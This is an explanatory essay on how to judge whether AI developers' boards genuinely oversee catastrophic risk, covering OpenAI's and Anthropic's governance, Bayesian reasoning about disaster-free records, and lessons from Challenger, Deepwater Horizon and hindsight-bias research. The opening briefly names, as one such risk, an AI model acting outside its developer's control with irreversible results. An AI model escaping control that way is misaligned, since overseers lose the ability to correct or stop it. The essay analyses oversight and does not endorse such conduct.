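# Judging board oversight of rare catastrophic risks without outcome evidence

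## What does a board do about catastrophic risk at an AI developer?

A board of directors is the group with final legal authority over a company. Shareholders usually elect the directors. The directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and they approve the company's largest decisions. The chief executive and other managers run the business from day to day.

Some decisions at a company that develops advanced AI affect catastrophic risk, which is the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, enables a cyberattack on power or water supplies, or acts outside its developer's control with irreversible results. Directors oversee this risk by informing themselves about it, questioning management, and intervening when needed, rather than by building or testing models themselves.

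It is hard to tell whether a particular board does this well. A few years of profits are at least a rough measure of how well a board chose its strategy, but a disaster that happens once in several decades, or has never happened, provides no such measure, so anyone judging the board needs other evidence.

### Directors, committees and what reaches them

OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) are incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts a corporation's affairs under the direction of its board. Boards delegate most of that authority to executives, who handle management decisions such as which safety tests to run on a new model. The board's oversight includes asking whether a failed test would really block the launch and checking that executives followed that rule last time.

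Some directors are also executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on its board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. Other directors are independent. Under a typical definition, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, independent directors are not employees or members of management and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Under the same clause, the board decides who qualifies.

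Boards divide detailed work among committees, small groups of directors who advise the full board or decide certain matters for it. OpenAI's commercial company must have one for audit and risk, one for pay, and one for nominations and governance, each made up only of independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. A committee's authority depends on what the board or the charter has granted it, and is hard to infer from the committee's title.

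Independent directors work part-time. Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's safety and risk committee, also runs the drug company Novartis. A board may meet four to twelve times a year and works from papers that managers wrote.

A director's rights to information matter about as much as a director's vote, because a worrying test result would pass through several people before reaching the board. A tester might see a model give useful help with a pathogen. The tester's team then decides whether the result is solid, a safety lead summarizes it along with forty other findings, and an executive decides whether it belongs in the board's papers and under what heading. At each step, someone with good reason to be brief, and perhaps a launch date to meet, chooses what to leave out. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the directors can still end up with a paragraph that raises no alarm. They can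 ask questions, but mostly about things they already know something about.

### Genuine and ceremonial oversight

A board's oversight is genuine if a credible warning would change a decision even at commercial cost, and ceremonial if the company has formalities such as committees, reports and minutes but makes the same decisions it would have made without oversight.

The test of a board's oversight is whether it changes what the company does when a credible warning reaches the directors shortly before a valuable launch. The comparison is with what the company would have done with the same executives, rivals and finances if the directors had had no say. If the two always match, the oversight is ceremonial, even if the directors spent many hours in meetings.

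The warning has to be credible because a board that stopped work at every rumour would obstruct the company without understanding the risk any better than a board that stopped nothing. The decision has to be costly to change because even a ceremonial board would postpone a product that was already late. Because costs vary, the difference between a ceremonial board and a genuine one is a matter of degree. Directors might hold a launch for two weeks but refuse to hold it for six months while a rival takes the market. One could describe a board by the largest loss it would accept on a warning of a given strength, which is close to zero for a ceremonial board and at least as large as the losses in real safety decisions for a genuine one.

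This definition separates the quality of oversight from several things that resemble it:

- A board may examine a launch closely, find that the warning does not hold up, and let the launch proceed. That oversight can be genuine although no decision changed.
- A cautious chief executive may cancel a launch before any director objects. The company is safer for it, but the episode is no evidence about the board.
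- Executives who expect a refusal may never propose the reckless plan. In that case the board has changed a decision without a vote, and the minutes contain no trace of it.

Counting vetoes would therefore misjudge boards in both directions.

### Three kinds of evidence and how to weigh them

An observer has to infer the counterfactual because nobody can see it directly. Outcome evidence concerns whether disasters happened. Process indicators are observable features of how directors oversee risk, such as meeting frequency, reporting lines or written policies. Responses to tests show what people did when they received a warning about a decision that was hard to change. The test may arise on its own, as in a dispute over a launch, or someone may stage it as an exercise.

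The likelihood ratio puts all of this evidence on one scale. It is the probability of an observation if oversight is genuine, divided by the probability of the same observation if oversight is ceremonial. If the ratio is near 1, we learn almost nothing from the observation, because it is about equally likely either way.

For example, a tenant moves into a flat and thinks the smoke alarm is as likely to be faulty, with a dead sensor, as working. Its green light is on, but the light shows only that the battery has charge. Suppose it glows on 98% of working alarms and 90% of faulty ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09. The tenant then holds a smoking match under the alarm, and it sounds. Suppose 95% of working alarms would sound in this test, and 5% of faulty ones would happen to go off at that moment. The ratio is now 0.95 / 0.05, or 19.

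The rule for updating a belief, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the tenant starts out 50% confident that the alarm works, the green light raises that to about 52%, while the alarm sounding in response to the match raises it to 95%. Had the alarm stayed silent, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.05 / 0.95 and the tenant's confidence would have dropped to 5%. A year without a fire would barely change it, since most flats go a year without a fire whether or not they have a working alarm.

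The ratio measures only the strength of the evidence, so the conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A sceptical tenant who began at odds of 1 to 9 would be at 19 to 9, or about 68%, after the match. Ratios can also be multiplied only when each observation adds independent evidence. Looking at the green light ten times does not justify multiplying 1.09 by itself ten times, because the same battery lights it every time. A committee charter, an annual report and a governance web page are similarly not independent evidence when they come from one legal department.

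Formal powers are also process indicators, and they are worth knowing in detail because they limit what oversight could achieve at a given company. Directors with no means of stopping a release will fail the counterfactual test however conscientious they are, though having the means doesn't guarantee that they will pass.

### OpenAI: a committee that can halt a release

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a commercial company that it controls. In October 2025 the commercial company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The Foundation holds 26% of the equity (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who protect the public's interest in charities, chose not to oppose the change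 after OpenAI accepted a set of conditions. California's conditions are in the memorandum, and Delaware's, which are largely the same, are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The conditions protect the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board. The SSC oversees and reviews the safety and security processes for model development and deployment. It can require mitigation measures, including halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Those thresholds are part of OpenAI's safety framework, the published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards before work continues. The committee can therefore check whether executives applied their own rules correctly and can also find those rules insufficient in a particular case.

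Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Stokel-Walker describes it, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates, rather than the board, ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The California memorandum also provides for a contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "an effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security. The memorandum contains no clause requiring the committee to vote in favor of every release, although an approval right ordinarily means that nothing goes ahead without approval. Without such a requirement, a committee with the power to block a release has to find out about it first, whereas a required vote would bring every release before the committee.

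The SSC's chair sits on the Foundation's board and cannot sit on the commercial one, but can attend every meeting of the commercial board and its committees. The chair receives whatever the commercial directors regularly receive, along with any additional material they get on safety and security. But if executives omit a test result from the directors' papers, the chair won't find it there either. A further condition could help, because it requires the commercial company to give the Foundation reasonable access to the company's research, models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

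The other unusual provision requires the directors of OpenAI's commercial company to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of stockholders or any other interest. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In most companies, a director who gave up a large profit to benefit people outside the company would have to explain how shareholders gained. OpenAI's directors have no such duty on safety and security issues, so they also cannot cite one as an excuse for neglecting safety.

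However, the rule applies only once somebody has classified a question as one of safety. Even then, the mission is broad enough that a director could sincerely believe a quick release serves humanity best. An outsider couldn't tell from the vote whether that was the director's reason.

The attorneys general have some means of holding OpenAI to these terms. The company must give California advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. It must also give 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. Senior people from the commercial company meet with the California attorney general's office quarterly. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing. Delaware also receives advance notice of significant governance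 changes. None of the conditions requires the SSC to publish its decisions. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals but points out that such companies have to disclose so little that outsiders can hardly tell how well they are governed.

### Anthropic: a trust that chooses directors

Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026, is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors work under a looser rule than OpenAI's. They must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic says this structure gives the board legal latitude to weigh wider effects when deciding, for example, whether to deploy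 a system. The structure permits caution but does not require it, so a director who let revenue tip a close safety decision would be following Anthropic's charter but violating OpenAI's.

Anthropic did not think latitude was enough, so it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors through a special share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the trust has five positions and that the sitting trustees fill vacancies by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

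The seven co-founders hold power separately, through a company they own. It has a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. That majority elects the other three directors, so public shareholders cannot elect any director while the founders agree. If the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, their votes generally follow the proportions in which ordinary shareholders voted (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

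The trust has no direct say over a model. Popular AI notes that, under the prospectus, trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If they thought a launch was reckless, they could advise against it, or replace directors and hope the new ones acted in time. Advance warning would give the new directors a more realistic chance of doing so. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the charter in force before the listing entitled the trust to notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

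Others can also overrule the trust on one of its four board seats, the "designated" one. When the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse consent and send the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on TechCrunch. The trust fills its other three seats freely and the founders fill three through their share, so the designated director decides which side has a majority. The nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors on that committee, but it exempts "controlled" companies, and KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's hold on the board. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

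Investors may also be able to terminate the arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of them could do so. In early October, loops found no such provision in the company's charter and presumed that it was in the trust agreement, which was not public. Both accounts predate the charter that took effect with the listing, so they do not show whether investors still have that option.

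Once most of the founders have left and their special share lapses, the directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to be in charge from then on.

Anthropic's prospectus is clear about who elects the directors but much less clear about who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" that such a decision go to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, takes the same filing to show who can pause a release, and asks whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. The two readings are compatible if an executive can pause a release without having to consult the directors first. Under general corporate law, a majority of the board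 could still order management to hold a model back, but there seems to be no rule that the question must go to the board.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

Microsoft, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which acquired xAI in early 2026, each have a single board that oversees AI along with the company's other businesses. Microsoft's 2024 report on responsible AI assigned oversight of the company's responsible AI policies to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Under Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, plans for handling dangerous capabilities go to internal management councils, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Meta's board has an audit and risk oversight committee that covers the whole company. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI planned to name individual "risk owners" for areas such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.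 These documents are all more than a year old, and the companies may have reassigned the responsibility since.

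## How much does a record without disasters prove?

No AI model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or SpaceX has caused a catastrophe so far. That record counts in favour of each company's board, but how much it counts depends on how likely the same record would have been under a worse board.

### Ten clean years under two boards

Suppose the chance of disaster is 1% a year at a company with ceremonial oversight and 0.1% a year at one with genuine oversight, and that each year is independent of the others. Nobody knows the real rates, but these probably overstate how much good oversight helps, since they assume it prevents nine disasters in ten.

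Under poor oversight, the chance of ten clean years in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or 90.4%. Under good oversight it is 0.999 multiplied by itself ten times, or 99.0%. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

0.990 / 0.904 ≈ 1.09

Ten years without a disaster have the same likelihood ratio as the green light on the tenant's smoke alarm, so they raise a 50% belief in the board to only 52%, and a sceptic's 10% belief to 11%.

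Longer records are better evidence, but the improvement is slow:

| Clean years | Chance under poor oversight | Chance under good oversight | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 1.01 | 50.2% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 1.09 | 52% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 331 | 3.6% | 71.8% | 20 | 95% |

It takes about 331 years without a disaster to provide roughly as much evidence as the tenant got from one smoking match. Few companies last that long. Even a company with good oversight would have a 28% chance of a disaster in that time, and one disaster would shift the odds tenfold toward bad oversight.

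Making the good board better hardly shortens the time needed to distinguish it from the poor one. Even if the good board eliminated the risk, ten years without a disaster would give a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.904, or 1.11, because the poor board also gets through a decade without one about nine times in ten.

### The rule of three

We can drop the two assumed rates and ask how high the true rate could be, given the record. Surgeons face this question when a new operation has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a formula from the statistician James Hanley, usually called the rule of three. If none of n patients has had a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 patients can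 rule out a death rate above 3% at that level of confidence, but cannot rule out 2%.

The formula follows from the same multiplication as before. If the complication has probability p for each patient, the chance of n clean operations is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p, so n × p is about 3.

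For boards, n is the number of firm-years, where one firm-year is one company operating for one year. Showing that the rate of disaster is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 firm-years without a disaster, the equivalent of ten companies operating for 300 years. Ten firm-years are too few for the shortcut, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26% a year. A company with a one-in-four chance of disaster every year would still get through a decade without one about one time in twenty.

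That 26% is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when several risks are combined. If none of ten different hazards has occurred in 100 years, applying the rule to each gives ten limits of 3% a year, which add up to 30%. Applying it once, to the event that any of the ten occurs, gives 3%. The record is the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes only from how the hazards were divided up. A director who used the 30% figure to choose between safety projects could spend money on the wrong one.

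*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a related criticism, that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. It advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". In practice, that means stating what one believed about the risk before seeing the record, explaining why, and then updating that belief on the record. Because every AI developer's record is short, the final estimate then depends mostly on the prior belief.

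### Perfect operation and very high reliability

Software engineers reached the same conclusion about aircraft. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, and manufacturers wanted to show by testing that their systems met that requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a test without failures could establish.

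They considered a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, and an observer who had no prior opinion about its reliability. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run without failure for a given time, say 1,000 hours, has an even chance of running that long again without one. To be 50% confident of a billion more hours without a failure, an observer would first need to watch the program run without one for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

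An observer with a favourable prior opinion can reach high confidence much sooner, but little of that confidence comes from the test. In the simplest version of the model, the prior opinion counts as b hours without failure, so after a failure-free test of t₀ hours the observer's median estimate of the time to the first failure is b + t₀. If b is a million hours, a thousand-hour test raises the estimate from 1,000,000 to 1,001,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini give an example with the same figures and conclude that the observer essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start.

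They also asked how far to trust a development method that has succeeded every time. If an observer has no prior opinion, n successes in n attempts imply a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that the next attempt succeeds. After ten safe model releases, the chance of disaster in the eleventh would be one in twelve. Hardly anyone believes a typical release is that dangerous. But anyone who thinks the danger is much lower has reasons other than the ten releases, such as test results or knowledge of what the model can do, and those reasons need checking.

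Combining several kinds of evidence may not fully make up for the weakness of each. Littlewood and Strigini examined a product that had passed a long test without failures and was developed with a method that had worked before. They found that an observer should trust it more than a product with only one of these advantages, but not dramatically more.

The engineers stood by their main conclusion in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), though they stressed that they had never set one numerical limit for all systems. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but once a simulation has run long enough, the main doubt is whether the test setup is trustworthy, and running it longer doesn't settle that. AI developers have the same problem when they test a model on millions of artificial tasks, because the model may behave differently on real ones.

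### Other companies and older models

Pooling companies gives a longer record. Five developers with ten clean years each have 50 clean firm-years, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raises a 50% belief that the boards are good to 61%. This is still weak evidence, and it bears on the wrong question, which is whether all five boards are good or all five are poor.

Suppose instead that four of the boards are certainly good and the doubt concerns only the fifth. The chance that all five companies go ten years without a disaster is then 86.9% if the fifth board is poor and 95.1% if it is good. The ratio is 1.09, the same as for the fifth company's ten years alone. The other four records are evidence about the fifth board only if there is some reason to think that the boards are alike.

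AI developers hire from one another and train their models in similar ways, so they may share a flaw that has not yet shown up at any of them. If they do, 50 years without a disaster, added up across these developers, are weaker evidence of safety than 50 independent years would be.

The same difficulty arises within one company when it releases a more capable model. A model too weak to help anyone make a biological weapon will not cause that disaster, whether the board is good or poor. Years spent selling such models therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 for that risk, however many there are. Only the years in which the disaster was possible count as evidence, and these are the most recent ones.

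As Littlewood and Strigini describe it, predicting a new product's reliability from older products means treating them all as members of one population, but the new product may differ in some important way that nobody has seen before. The old and new products must therefore be very similar for the prediction to hold. They found that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software. The problem also applies to AI models, since developers sell each new model on how it differs from the last.

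The boards have also changed. As of early December 2026, OpenAI had gone about fourteen months without a disaster under its present arrangements, counting from its restructuring, and Anthropic a few weeks, counting from its stock market listing.

For human extinction, some philosophers doubt that a clean record counts at all. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people will always find a past without human extinction, however dangerous it was, because otherwise nobody would be left to look. ("Anthropic" here refers to observers, not the company.) Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that this biases estimates drawn from history. One reply to the original argument is that observers are more likely to exist today if the past was safe, so their existence is some evidence of safety. The dispute matters little for judging a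 board, because even if ten years of survival count in full, the ratio is only 1.09.

### Clean records that misled

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA had flown 24 earlier shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely they had thought such a loss was. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers estimated around 1 in 100 flights and management around 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, Feynman pointed out, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

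The 24 flights could not have settled that disagreement. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights was 79%, and if the managers were right, it was nearly 100%. The record favoured management by a ratio of 1.27, although the two estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights were compatible with losing about one shuttle in eight. (NASA flew 135 missions before retiring the shuttle in 2011, and lost two.)

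Better evidence was available. NASA's range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type the shuttle used as boosters, and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that carefully selecting and inspecting parts might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials set these figures aside because the rockets had carried no people.

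The officials also used their record to explain away warnings. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the boosters on several earlier flights. On one flight it had eroded a third of a seal's radius, and an experiment had shown that a seal failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. Officials therefore claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through one of its beams. The designers had not meant the beam to crack, so the crack showed that something was wrong and there was no safety factor. Nobody understood why the seals had survived, so nobody could predict how deep the damage would go on the next flight.

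NASA's rules for the main engines loosened in a similar way. In civil aviation, a cracked turbine blade counts as a failure. Engineers found cracks in the shuttle's blades, and the certification criteria came to count only a completely broken blade as a failure. By that definition, no engine had yet failed. Anyone who relies on a clean record should therefore find out who decided what counts as a failure, and when.

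Managers of the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* had an accurate safety record, but it covered the wrong risk. Transocean owned the rig, and BP had hired it to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, two senior managers from each company flew out for what the companies called a management visibility tour. They had come to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work, according to NASA's safety message *February Is For Remembrance*. They also came to check for workplace hazards found on other rigs.

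The well blew out about seven hours after the visitors landed, killing eleven people. The captain was still showing the visitors around when the drilling crew noticed abnormal pressures, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011). The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who studied the visit, argues in *Management walk-arounds* that safety tours too often concentrate on "slips, trips and falls" and neglect the hazards that could destroy the whole installation. All four visitors had worked as drilling engineers or rig managers, and Hopkins believes they would almost certainly have recognised the warning signs and stopped work if they had paid attention to the well.

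The seven-year injury record was genuine, and it was probably good evidence about handrails, lifting and protective equipment. A blowout depends on other things, such as the cement at the bottom of the well, how people read pressure tests, and the valves on the sea floor. Good habits with handrails are about as likely on a rig whose valves work as on one whose valves don't, so the injury record had a likelihood ratio near 1 for a blowout.

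The reports BP's senior people received had the same gap. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reproduces the company's safety figures for the Gulf in 2009, which show no deaths and no major incidents. The company reported no numbers for overdue inspections, completed assessments of major accident risk, or actions closed after those assessments. A quarterly report with wider coverage went to senior executives and the board of directors, but it set no targets. It also did not show whether the barriers against a major accident were working, so a director could have read every issue without seeing anything to ask about.

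Events relevant to the risk of a disaster were happening all the while. Transocean recorded 121 well control events across its operations in 2009. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 71 of these were kicks, in which oil, gas or water enters a well unexpectedly. An uncontrolled kick can become a blowout. The presidential Oil Commission on the spill found that, with no major crises and very high returns, the industry had succumbed to "a false sense of security". Norway's offshore regulator also found in its accident investigations that companies had treated a safe history as reliable information about risk, so they assumed that their safety barriers were sound when incidents declined.

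### Near misses that look like successes

People seem to make this mistake even when someone shows them how close the disaster was. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager had made doubtful decisions under time pressure, including leaving a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Only the ending differed between versions of the story. In one the mission succeeded, in another the flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived by luck, and in a third the spacecraft was lost through bad luck.

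Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager who lost the spacecraft, even though the lucky manager's mission had revealed the flaw just as clearly as the failed mission had. In further experiments, people who had learned of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who had not. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to a drop in how dangerous the situation felt, as distinct from its calculated risk.

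These cases were hypothetical and the participants had little at stake, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real boardroom. But the finding matches what happened with the shuttle's seals, where professionals with a great deal at stake treated each damaged seal that held as a reason to fly again.

### When a record is good evidence

Some records deserve the trust that people put in them. Littlewood and Strigini accept that products with very high reliability exist, and that operating statistics can demonstrate it when a great many copies have been in use. Their example is the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. (They add that this was before a large outage in January 1990.)

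A record also becomes informative sooner when failures are more frequent. If the yearly chance of disaster were 10% under poor oversight and 1% under good, a clean record would reach a ratio of 20 in about 31 years instead of 331. At 50% and 5%, it would take five years. A board's record on routine service outages may therefore be informative within a few years if the systems and the people stay much the same, which is a hard condition for an AI developer to meet.

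Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can help estimate a risk when disasters are rare. Feynman made this point against NASA's managers. He argued that if the true risk of losing a shuttle was not tiny, flights would show troubles and near failures, and ordinary statistics could then give a reasonable estimate. Shuttle flights did show such troubles and near failures.

A rough calculation shows how much near misses might add. Suppose that near misses in which only the last safeguard held occur on average six times in three years under poor oversight and 1.5 times under good oversight, and that a company has just one in three years. If such events arise independently, the likelihood ratio in favor of good oversight is about 22, which is higher than the ratio from three centuries without a disaster.

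However, the calculation assumes that companies notice and report every near miss. If the poorly overseen company records only a quarter of its six near misses, the expected number in its files is also 1.5, and the ratio drops to 1. If it records even fewer, a short list becomes evidence of bad oversight. Before the Macondo blowout, American law did not require the offshore industry to report or track near misses. The Oil Commission found that the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries, but the lowest reported injury rate. It is unlikely that American rigs had both unusually many deaths and unusually few injuries, and the commission suspected that many injuries had gone unreported.

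In *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) compared major American airlines' rates of non-fatal incidents and accidents with their passengers' risk of death, and found a slightly negative correlation. The correlation should have been positive if small mishaps were a reliable guide to large ones. Fatal crashes were so rare that chance could easily have made it negative, and careful airlines may also have reported more incidents. Either way, Barnett and Wang found no evidence that passengers would have been safer choosing the airline with the fewest incidents.

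Counting can also spoil the data. Transocean required every worker on the rig to submit a daily card describing something safe or unsafe they had seen. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, crew members told investigators that the quota produced unnecessary cards, that safety meetings discussed the number of cards rather than their content, and that some people held back for fear of getting a colleague disciplined.

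Investigators of a near miss try to establish how it began, which safeguard stopped it, and whether that safeguard would work next time, none of which a count of near misses shows. How people describe the event also matters. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. One of the situations they tested was deep-water drilling.

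Such an event occurred at the Macondo well on 8 March 2010, when the well kicked (fluid from the surrounding rock entered it) and the crew was slow to respond. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP had an electronic system for reporting incidents but did not use it to look for underlying causes or to follow up on corrections. Six weeks later, on the day of the managers' visit, oil and gas flowed into the same well for almost an hour before anyone noticed.

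## Does a disaster show that the board failed?

After a disaster, two biases make people more likely to conclude that the directors should have seen it coming, whether or not they should have. Hindsight bias leads people to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. Outcome bias leads them to rate the same decision as worse when it happened to turn out badly.

Suppose a board allows a launch after its advisers put the chance of serious harm at 1 in 1,000, and the harm occurs. An observer with hindsight bias thinks any competent adviser would have said 1 in 20. An observer with outcome bias accepts the figure of 1 in 1,000 but still judges the directors more harshly than if the launch had gone well. Documents from before the launch can help correct hindsight bias but not outcome bias.

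### Judging how likely something was

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that began this research. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of a real event, such as the war of 1814 between British forces and the Gurkas of Nepal. One group read no ending, while four other groups each read a different ending, presented as true. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

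Students who weren't told the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while students who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurka victory was 21% without an ending and 38% among students who read that the Gurkas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one students rated the reported ending as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, on average.

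The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the passage was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British won rated this as highly relevant, while those who read that the Gurkas won rated it much less relevant. In the same way, a memo that was one of forty findings before a launch could look like the obvious warning after a disaster.

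Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending, but knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed how people who did not know the ending had answered, and knowing it themselves raised their guesses by 8.7 points. An investigator who decides what a director must have realised has much the same task as these students.

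Hindsight can also distort witnesses' memories of what they expected. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. If they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A safety manager who sincerely recalls being very worried before a disaster may therefore be mistaken.

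Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failed replications, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no difference in its main analysis, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12.

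The wider literature gives hindsight bias more support. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016), a law review essay, cites one review of 95 studies and another of 122, and concludes that the bias is real but far from decisive in every case. The bias probably exists, but experiments using short accounts of distant wars are a poor guide to how strongly it would affect an inquiry into a catastrophe.

### A flood before and after

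The experiment in Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) comes closer to a board's position. American courts often describe reasonable care with Judge Learned Hand's formula, which says that someone should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

In the experiment, a city had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch its drawbridge through the winter, when ice or debris could collect under the bridge and flood the riverbank. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring the operator was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%.

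Seventy-six Stanford students watched half an hour of slides with recorded testimony. Some saw a planning hearing at which a city was deciding whether to hire an operator. Others saw a trial in which the city had not hired one, a flood had come in the first winter, and the owner of a damaged bakery was suing. The six witnesses gave practically the same testimony in both versions. Of the students who saw the hearing, 24% wanted to hire the operator, while 58% of those who saw the trial found the city liable for not having done so.

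Part of such a jump could be sound reasoning. Someone who considers yearly flood risks of 5% and 15% equally likely should become 75% confident in the 15% figure after a flood in the first winter, because a flood is three times as likely at that risk. But the judge in the recording had told the students to use only the information available when the city made its choice, which did not include the flood.

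The students in the experiment decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate. A trial may also put people in a mood to assign blame. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge both limits, and add that this mood would hurt a city facing a real lawsuit too.

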